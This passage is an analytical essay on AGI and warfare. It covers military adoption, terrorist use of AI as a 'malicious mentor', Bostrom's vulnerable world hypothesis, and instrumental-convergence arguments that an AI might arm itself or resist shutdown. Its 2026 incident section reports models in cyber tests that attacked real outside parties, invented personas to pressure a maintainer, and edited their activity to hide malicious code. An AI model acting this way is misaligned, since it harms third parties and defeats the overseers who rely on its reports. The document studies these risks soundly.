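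Weapons have to go through the same stages. Fearon points out that if an AGI devised a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, people would still have to build factories and settle thousands of details, often while disagreeing about what they wanted. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, notes that AGI would have no military effect until someone connected it to hardware or infrastructure. Armed forces also test new equipment before they trust it, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a major obstacle to US military adoption.

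Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a well-integrated AGI would win easily. Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's successful attack on France in 1940 was a gamble, because the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots that enemies would find and exploit, a particular problem for early AGI because its abilities are so uneven.

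The military advantage of speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting, and any system that works well soon becomes a target. Weisiger concludes that an army using AGI would need constant supplies of new equipment, so how much it gained from thinking faster would depend on its factories.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is more sceptical still. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. Even under his unusually strict definition, which requires one system to exceed people in every area of thought, this forecast already looks far too confident now that AI agents can finish a day's programming and produce new research mathematics. His argument about judgement is stronger. Sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data, but people still have to decide what a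 war is for and what they are willing to risk. He expects the main trouble to come from familiar human failings, such as leaders who trust the software too much and start long wars that it cannot win for them. This is a good reason not to expect easy victories, but it would not stop a determined government from using AGI to fight.

### Four contests in future warfare

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), Geist and six colleagues at RAND try to work out in more detail how AI would change four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

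They expect AI to favour quantity. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example of 300 superb robotic fighters against 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter can destroy nine drones for every fighter lost. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

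- Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, because tripling the size of a force cancels a ninefold advantage in quality. In the past, the larger force usually cost more overall. But a robotic aircraft needs no pilot, cockpit or ejection seat, and Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that one simple model would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter. The law assumes all the aircraft on both sides can fight at once, so it would exaggerate the value of drones that arrived a few at a time.

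They adopt Geist's view that AI-run deception could defeat AI-run surveillance. They expect senior officers to keep setting goals and local units to keep deciding how to reach them, because each level knows things the other does not. They also think AI could help cyber defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems would themselves become targets.

These findings are preliminary, and the Lanchester calculation is a model rather than evidence from a real battle. But they suggest that inventing the best AI might matter less than adapting an armed force to it. A country that kept buying a few expensive aircraft could lose to one with worse AI, more factories and better decoys.

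### Faster adoption and states without nuclear weapons

AGI might also speed up its own adoption. Unlike electricity, an AGI could redesign production lines, write the software and prepare training for the troops. Pimpale notes that a government would have to give an AI security clearance only once, however many copies it ran. People would still need to build and approve things, so this would shorten the delay but not remove it.

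Some military uses of AI have already spread quickly. Joshi told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, while drones that guide themselves on the final approach hit more than 80 per cent of the time and require only about half an hour of operator training. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help plan its operations. These cases are evidence against the view that military adoption generally takes decades. But they involved adding software to existing drones, aircraft and missiles, which is much easier than building a new kind of force.

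AI itself has also advanced faster than many people expected. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and that it would then take more than a few years to integrate widely. A year later OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, although Mueller's definition is stricter and requires a system that can improve itself. Faster invention does not directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main claim is about diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them, and by the same reasoning an impressive model should not disprove it on its own. But according to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Rapid progress towards superintelligence challenges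 that claim more directly.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, which Fearon and Weisiger both acknowledge is a larger gap in the case for deterrence. Fearon thinks the first states to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory from these countries, or minor territory that a nuclear power would not risk nuclear war to keep. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He adds that if one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, its conventional forces could gain a great advantage, at least for a while. But he expects AGI to help defenders more on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. He is more worried that AGI will help terrorists and other small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

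Weisiger replies that a state can win battles and still fail to get what it wants afterwards. The United States had overwhelming military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. That difficulty might discourage a state from trying to conquer a weaker neighbour with AGI, but it would do little to protect the neighbour if the state tried anyway.

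## The view that the main danger is criminals and terrorists

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon's greater worry is that AGI will spread weapons of mass destruction, including to lone individuals and "groups ambiguously connected with states". These actors do not need to win a war, and the threat of nuclear retaliation does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

### Ability and motive

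Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation. Planning and carrying out such an attack takes special knowledge.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial stake in how people see these risks. He reasons that a person who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a stable personality, who has a lot to lose and little reason to kill at random. A disturbed loner might want to but could not make the weapon. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed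 five people in 2001. Amodei thinks these cases become famous because they are so rare.

A model with expert skill would break this pattern, because anyone could pay to use it. The model would only need to be able to explain what a good virologist knows. It would not have to be superintelligent or invent anything new, so this view depends on less progress in AI than the idea of a decisive weapon does.

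Many terrorists are already well educated, though. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in September 2026, recalls a study he co-wrote of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. Amodei answers such evidence by arguing that if an attack takes skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, regardless of how skilled the others who wanted to try were. That is a fair criticism of a sample drawn from major attacks. Bergen instead concludes that educated militants may be well placed to use AI.

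### The malicious mentor

"Mentor" is the important word in Mitre's phrase "malicious mentor" because a mentor, unlike a textbook, can ask what happened when an experiment failed, explain why, and suggest what to try next. Amodei compares this to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, except that it would probably last for weeks or months. He worries more about this patient help with the steps that go wrong than about a model revealing one dangerous fact.

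Mitre also told the senators that AI agents might do some of the tasks themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can already operate biological design tools and laboratory equipment. A user with such an agent would not have to understand every step and might have less to do by hand.

How much of the work an agent could do depends on the weapon. A cyberattack is almost entirely computer work, so an agent might do all of it. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, expertise is also the main obstacle to biological weapons, whereas a nuclear weapon would still require enrichment and large-scale industry, however good the advice. Fearon suggests that AGI might also begin to spread nuclear "or at least radiological" capabilities, but this is the least convincing part of his list.

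### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money and wanted to kill people, but could not make biological weapons work. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a programme with millions of dollars to spend and a leader who had done doctoral studies in virology. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs its history with the help of key insiders.

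In 1990 and 1993 the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed tonnes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people by Bergen's count and 14 by Amodei's, and injured hundreds more.

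Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). If so, a good mentor might have helped the cult a great deal. *AI and Cheap Weapons* claims that technical help would have made the cult's weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal".

This is too confident, because ignorance was only part of the problem. The cult sprayed its supposed botulinum toxin even though mice had shown no ill effects from it. Its members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failures it examines to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. An AI adviser could have pointed out the mistakes, but Asahara might not have listened.

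However, the case is not very reassuring about detection. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. A more competent group could have made better use of those two years, and Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if mass destruction became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one so far.

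Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a few common materials. Even if Szilard kept this secret, others would eventually work it out. Governments might then ban the materials, search homes and watch everyone continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since the alternative is a complete breakdown of law and order.

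The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation.
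- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use.

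AGI could create such a vulnerability without changing the underlying science, because how easy a weapon is to make depends partly on the help available. A disease that only a few specialists could produce might become an "easy nuke" if a machine could guide other people through making it. But Bostrom does not show that such a weapon exists. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

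He also argues that a general defence against such inventions would require constant surveillance of the whole world. Ćirković replies with a proposal to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation, which would be far less intrusive but might fail if it missed even one person.

### From ability to attack

A simple illustration shows why a small change in ability could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that everyone who has both the intent and the ability makes one attempt:

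attempts = people with intent × share who are able

- Before AGI: 1,000 × 1% = 10
- With AGI: 1,000 × 5% = 50

The number of possible attackers rises from 10 to 50, although nobody has become more violent. But an attacker who has the ability must also obtain materials, avoid detection, keep their nerve and overcome any defences. Suppose each possible attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting past all of these, independently of the others. The chance of at least one successful attack is then about 10 per cent with 10 people and 39 per cent with 50. If better defences cut each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the risk from 50 people falls to about 10 per cent.

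AI could affect these other obstacles too. Intelligence services look for suspicious purchases and laboratory activity. GNET points out that AI doesn't remove the physical constraints but lets people do their early learning with a chatbot, away from the specialist networks where someone might notice them. The company running the chatbot might notice instead, unless the attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer. AI could also change how many people want to carry out an attack. Klein, a researcher at Moonshot, told DW that chatbots can validate grievances and encourage people in what they already believe, although she said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

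Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that would-be attackers may lose their nerve. A biological attack might infect the attacker, and it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of patient work, and most disturbed people might not manage that. Attackers also have simpler methods. Bergen notes that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax.

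Amodei replies that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and that a motive for a biological attack needs to arise only once. He would bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but thinks the risk is serious when added up across millions of people and a few years. He also says that methods of murder go in and out of fashion as killers copy one another. If that is right, killers may not always prefer guns and vehicles, and one successful biological attack could inspire others.

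### Crime for profit

Extortion, fraud and theft need separate treatment because the people who commit them usually want to live and spend the money, so the threat of prison can deter them. A fraud that works once in a thousand attempts may still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing. AGI would help these criminals largely by letting them make more attempts. One fraudster could run thousands of agents, each holding a convincing conversation with a different victim.

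Such criminals still have to find victims who can pay, and then move the money without getting caught. They also have reason to avoid causing a disaster, which would bring a much larger police response. An extortionist who disables a company's computers generally wants the company to survive long enough to pay. None of this would restrain someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible. The two groups overlap when an extortionist threatens mass murder. Bostrom includes extortionists among the people who would destroy cities if nuclear weapons were easy to make.

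Profitable crime is the more immediate danger, and attackers have already used AI in recorded cybercrimes. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that serious cyber risks have arrived and that biological ones may soon follow. He still worries more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and computer defences have a better chance of keeping up. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised quickly for huge numbers of people.

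### Mass subversion

Fearon thinks AGI would also help small groups carry out "mass subversion", by which he means influence campaigns that spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together for their own benefit. Such a campaign needs no laboratory, and the harm would build gradually. The distrust could also make other dangers harder to handle, because a country whose citizens trusted nobody would struggle to agree on rules for AI or persuade people to take a vaccine.

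Fearon concedes that subversion through propaganda is already happening through changes in media and doesn't need much help from AI, so AGI might add less to it than to weapons. He is also pessimistic about remedies. The United States and China have a common interest in keeping AGI-enabled weapons from terrorists, even if the technology's legitimate uses make that extremely difficult. But states have less reason to cooperate against subversion, because they take part in propaganda contests themselves.

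### Are skill and materials still the bottleneck?

Several terrorism specialists doubt that AI will change the threat much. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' operational ability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes the more likely cases only moderately worse.

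The group Tech Against Terrorism has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or other mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). But these cases do not show that the attacks would have failed without AI, and help with conventional violence is poor evidence of whether AI could help with weapons of mass destruction.

For those weapons, the main objection is that the hardest skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by practice and cannot easily write them down. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites an argument that even using a bread machine takes some tacit knowledge, despite the instruction manual. Growing a dangerous organism would presumably take much more.

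Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this barrier is overrated. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words what such success requires. They also found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. However, Danzig had already said that chemistry was easier to learn from a recipe, and accurate guidance does not show that a novice could follow it.

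Trials could settle part of this dispute by having untrained people do harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills, some with AI and some with only the internet. If the AI group succeeded about as often as trained biologists, tacit skill would no longer be much of a barrier. If its members knew what to do but kept spoiling their samples, the sceptics would be right, at least until machines could do the handling. Access to materials is a separate barrier and needs its own test. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order for a dangerous sequence, which suggests this barrier was weaker than it should have been.

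Investigators could also compare failed plots to see whether people who used AI got further before getting stuck. A few years without a biological attack would prove little, because such attacks are rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that bioterrorism accounts for 0.02 per cent of terrorist attacks in history, so even a fivefold increase would bring it to one attack in a thousand.

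## The view that an AI system could arm itself

Governments, terrorists and fraudsters would use AI for their own goals. Turchin and Denkenberger ask what would happen if an AI system had far-reaching goals and acquired weapons to pursue them.

Their argument builds on one that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. He reasoned that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody switching the system off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom later listed five such goals: self-preservation, stable goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Turchin and Denkenberger add militarisation, which they define as making both instruments that can "kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations" and plans for winning a contest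 for world domination. By this definition, a system could militarise through hacking, blackmail or mass manipulation, without using guns.

### From a goal to a weapon

Suppose an AI system has a goal that covers the whole world or never ends. People and other systems will have plans that conflict with that goal, and some of them may be strong enough to stop the system. It then has a reason to gain power over them before they act, and to do that it needs some means of coercion.

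Even a kind goal would lead an AI system to arm itself. A system built to protect everyone would have to be able to reach everyone, including people whose governments wanted to keep it out. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the Soviet Union, whose communist government promised workers a better life and then spent a large part of the country's resources on the Cold War.

They expect such a system to face four kinds of enemy:

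- Its owners can switch it off, so it would have to trick them or find a flaw in the software that confines it.
- States hold most of the world's power. A nuclear state would regard any attempt to disarm it as an act of war, even if nobody died.
- Rival teams might build another system with different goals. Stopping them could be more urgent than disarming states, and might start with erased hard drives, errors slipped into code and late-night calls to intimidate researchers.
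- Rival AI systems might appear almost at once. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times over one year, Turchin and Denkenberger reckon that the second system would arrive about eight hours after the first.

The eight-hour figure is only an illustration, since they accept that most AI teams work on specialised systems. With ten serious teams, the same calculation gives a gap of about five weeks. They add that a system that had defeated all its enemies might keep arming itself in case a new rival appeared later or arrived from space.

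### Why an early system might be more violent

A superintelligence far ahead of everyone could perhaps disarm its rivals quietly. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a system that is only slightly ahead to be more dangerous. Some of its rivals might be hidden, including copies of itself on other machines, and it might be unable to hunt them down one at a time. It might instead cause a catastrophe large enough to stop anyone from building more AI, for example by provoking a nuclear war. If AI improved slowly, several systems of similar strength would coexist and invest more in destructive weapons and less in subtle ones. A system could also crash partway through a war and leave its weapons running uncontrolled.

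The catastrophe plan requires the system to have its own energy supply and a safe location, as Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge. But an early AGI would probably run in large data centres that depend on power stations, spare parts and technicians, so a nuclear war could easily destroy it along with its rivals.

Turchin and Denkenberger's other claim about the early stage is more plausible. They expect the winner to be a system whose owners also wanted to dominate the world, which probably means a military project, though the system might turn on its owners after they had won. A system that rebelled early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program that pays close attention to the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes a larger program and long periods of work on itself. The system would also have made enemies of its owners. A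 system that cooperated with its owners would avoid these problems, and they could restart it if it crashed.

If that is right, an early system would hardly need to arm itself, because people would arm it willingly. Its owners would also find it very hard to tell a loyal system from one waiting for a better moment to act against them.

### War for a state and war for itself

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish "ASI-enabled" warfare, in which a state uses an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to seek global domination, from "ASI-directed" warfare, in which the ASI seeks domination for itself. Draper (2020) had already warned in an earlier version of the paper that one could turn into the other.

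Carayannis and Draper think politicians would cause an AI system to arm itself. In their scenario, programmers design a system to benefit all of humanity, and a government then orders them to make it serve one nation. The hurried changes conflict with the original goals, and for some time the system cannot reconcile them. It comes to distrust the people who alter it and grows more willing to take risks. It may at first fight for its country, but if the changes have also taught it to value its own power, it may eventually fight against that country. They propose a global peace treaty as the remedy.

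Much of their case comes from Turchin and Denkenberger, so the two papers do not provide independent support for the idea. They also imagine software with explicit goals that a programmer can edit. Developers shape today's models by training them on examples and feedback, and nobody can simply read a model's goals in its code. A government could still make a company retrain a model to drop its objections to killing, and the company might not know what else the training had changed.

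Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a military AI system would be better at violence than at negotiation, and so would tend to use violence to solve problems. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might use superintelligence to place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, only for the system to escape control and take the state's place.

### Would fighting make sense?

The argument applies most clearly to a system whose goal has no limits in space or time. Most jobs people give to AI have such limits. A system that has to plan one convoy's route by Friday gains nothing from ruling the world and doesn't need to exist after Friday. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a system without an aim of world domination would probably have little effect on world events. This is hard to accept, since a system with limited goals could still direct a country's air force.

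They also argue that competition would force every system to behave like a conqueror for a while, as civilians become soldiers in wartime, because any system that refused would lose and disappear. This argument holds only if a system has some reason to survive and at least one rival is already trying to dominate the rest.

Even a system with unlimited goals might do better by trading or obeying. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which rational agents cooperate as long as they gain more that way than by taking resources by force. If complete victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, a system that can get 20 by working with people should fight only if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. An early AGI that depended on people for electricity would probably have a much lower chance. But if the system expects its owners to replace it with a successor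 that has different goals, cooperation is worth almost nothing to it, and even a 2 per cent chance of victory could look attractive. A weak system that expects to be replaced might therefore be more dangerous than its abilities suggest.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general objection. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this alone shows that AI systems will seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might also have several goals, some of which might rule out violence.

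Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis in 2021. They proved that, for most of the goals a system could have, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Shutting down closes off all of them. In a simple case, a system can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes from best to worst, and shutdown comes first in only two, so staying on is better in the other four. If staying on gave the system 99 outcomes to choose from, shutdown would come first in only 1 per cent of the possible rankings.

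Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most systems would prefer Dreamland to the real world, and engineers could make a dangerous system safe by teaching it about Dreamland. If this would not work, then the number of available outcomes is weak evidence of what a system will do. Developers don't pick a model's values at random, so the values it ends up with may be very different from most possible values. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce a system's options, since it might leave the system with fewer agents to interact with.

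These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence by itself produces a drive to conquer, but they are less reassuring about weapons. Thorstad's arguments concern the permanent loss of human control, and a system could kill a great many people while pursuing a much smaller goal.

He also trusts models' answers too much. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and treated its refusal as evidence that language models can weigh one goal against another. Tests later in 2026 showed how far a model's answers can differ from its actions.

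### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether several models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards, which was its usual practice at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

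In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic also found break-ins by its models during its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July, and noted that OpenAI had announced nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth case in its records. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used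 credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it had revised this view. It now thought the models had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and "recklessness", by trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that any model had goals beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

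AISI similarly concluded that the agents acted to complete the exercise and that deception was a by-product. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits, though in others it misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

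This behaviour is alarming, but it differs from the drive that Turchin and Denkenberger describe. They would expect a system to gather power that outlasts any single task, resist its owners and sabotage its rivals. The models in these tests attacked outsiders to finish one exercise. None of AISI's agents tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's other systems. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. Such cooperation could be dangerous in its own right, but it does not fit the expectation that a system would sabotage its rivals.

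If intelligence itself caused the behaviour, it should also get worse as models improve. But in Anthropic's replica of one type of faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement. The comparison is shaky because, in a related simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

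The tests do support a weaker form of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and credentials because they would help it do something else, as Omohundro would have predicted, even though its task was small and limited. But the task was to hack into something, so the tests cannot show whether a model given peaceful work would also turn to coercion.

The evidence about motive is also incomplete. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding nothing worse than recklessness, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It mainly examined the models' actions and written reasoning, and the reasoning may not be honest. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A model that kept its access to a system after finishing the job, or built up an arsenal that no task required, would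 be much better evidence for Turchin and Denkenberger's view.

The difference might not matter much to an army. A commander who ordered a system like Mythos 5 to disable an enemy's radar by morning could find that it had attacked a neutral country's power grid only because that helped it carry out the order.

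## The view that specialised AI is dangerous enough, and what generality adds

Armed forces were using AI much simpler than Mythos 5 to choose targets before any model broke out of a test. Some researchers therefore think AI weapons are already a serious problem, whether or not anyone builds AGI. Their evidence about present weapons is strong, but it is less clear that AGI would add little to the danger. That depends on what one general system can do that a collection of specialised ones cannot.

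### Small models on the battlefield

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy has been wrong to treat the computing power that goes into an AI system as a measure of its danger. Ukrainian forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end AI chips. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed to train a program to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Rules about the largest models would not affect the Ukrainian models or a program trained on Zhousidun.

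Gupta and Reddie judge a weapon by how cheaply one side can use it to destroy what the other has paid for. By that measure, a small program can matter a great deal. If average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 per cent of the time, as Joshi said, they need five to seven drones for each hit. With software that hits 80 per cent of the time, they need fewer than two, so the army gains as much from the software as it would from making four or five times as many drones.

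Specialised AI also helps choose human targets. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) discuss three Israeli systems (Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy) that drew on personal data to recommend targets in Gaza. None of them was a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the systems' error-prone predictions contributed to a heavy civilian death toll.

### A drug-design program turned to poisons

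The best-known experiment on this subject began when the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's staff had never thought about it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how they then changed their program, MegaSyn, to favour molecules that it predicted would be toxic, which it normally avoids.

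In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. These included VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few milligrams, and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had contained no nerve agents. The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be even deadlier. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work ran on a 2015 Mac. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the team left details out of its paper, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

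Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program but did not show how poisonous its designs were. The people who redirected it were the experts who had built it. Aum Shinrikyo would have gained little from a list of 40,000 untested molecules, since it already knew of a working nerve agent and had trouble with other parts of the job. A state laboratory might gain more. Some of the molecules are not on official watchlists, as Gupta and Reddie note, so a government could perhaps develop one without attracting the usual attention.

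### Cyber agents without superintelligence

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a similar case about software in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They describe an agent that plans and carries out a whole cyber operation for a state, and they expect one long before superintelligence. Specialised tools already existed for nearly every stage of an attack, but there was no reliable planner that could decide what to do next and assign work to them.

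They think states will want these agents in order to threaten power, water and fuel supplies. A small state that cannot afford nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate on its own if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Governments that fear falling behind could field such agents before testing them properly. Losing control of one could be worse than losing control of a drone, which eventually runs out of fuel. An agent can copy itself onto machines around the world, and defenders might never be sure they had found every copy.

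One objection is that today's AI is too fragile to work unsupervised against an enemy that tries to confuse it. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret a computer network much more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows fixed and labelled formats. They also cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms of a few hundred kilobytes each, which could not adapt but still caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. But those worms spread easily partly because they were small, and a capable language model is vastly larger and needs expensive chips. Dubber and Lazar accept that a model spread across many hijacked machines would run slowly, but they think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

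The planner is harder to reconcile with the claim that specialised AI is enough. The idea of autonomous cyber agents predates today's language models. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) set out a NATO design for agents that would patrol military networks and destroy enemy malware. But Kott (2018) wrote in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that AI could not yet support an agent able to act intelligently in an environment as complex as a real battlefield. General-purpose models that can plan over many steps have since narrowed this gap. Dubber and Lazar give good reasons to think that such a weapon doesn't require superintelligence, but the planner, which was the missing component, is also the most general one.

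### Present harms and talk of the future

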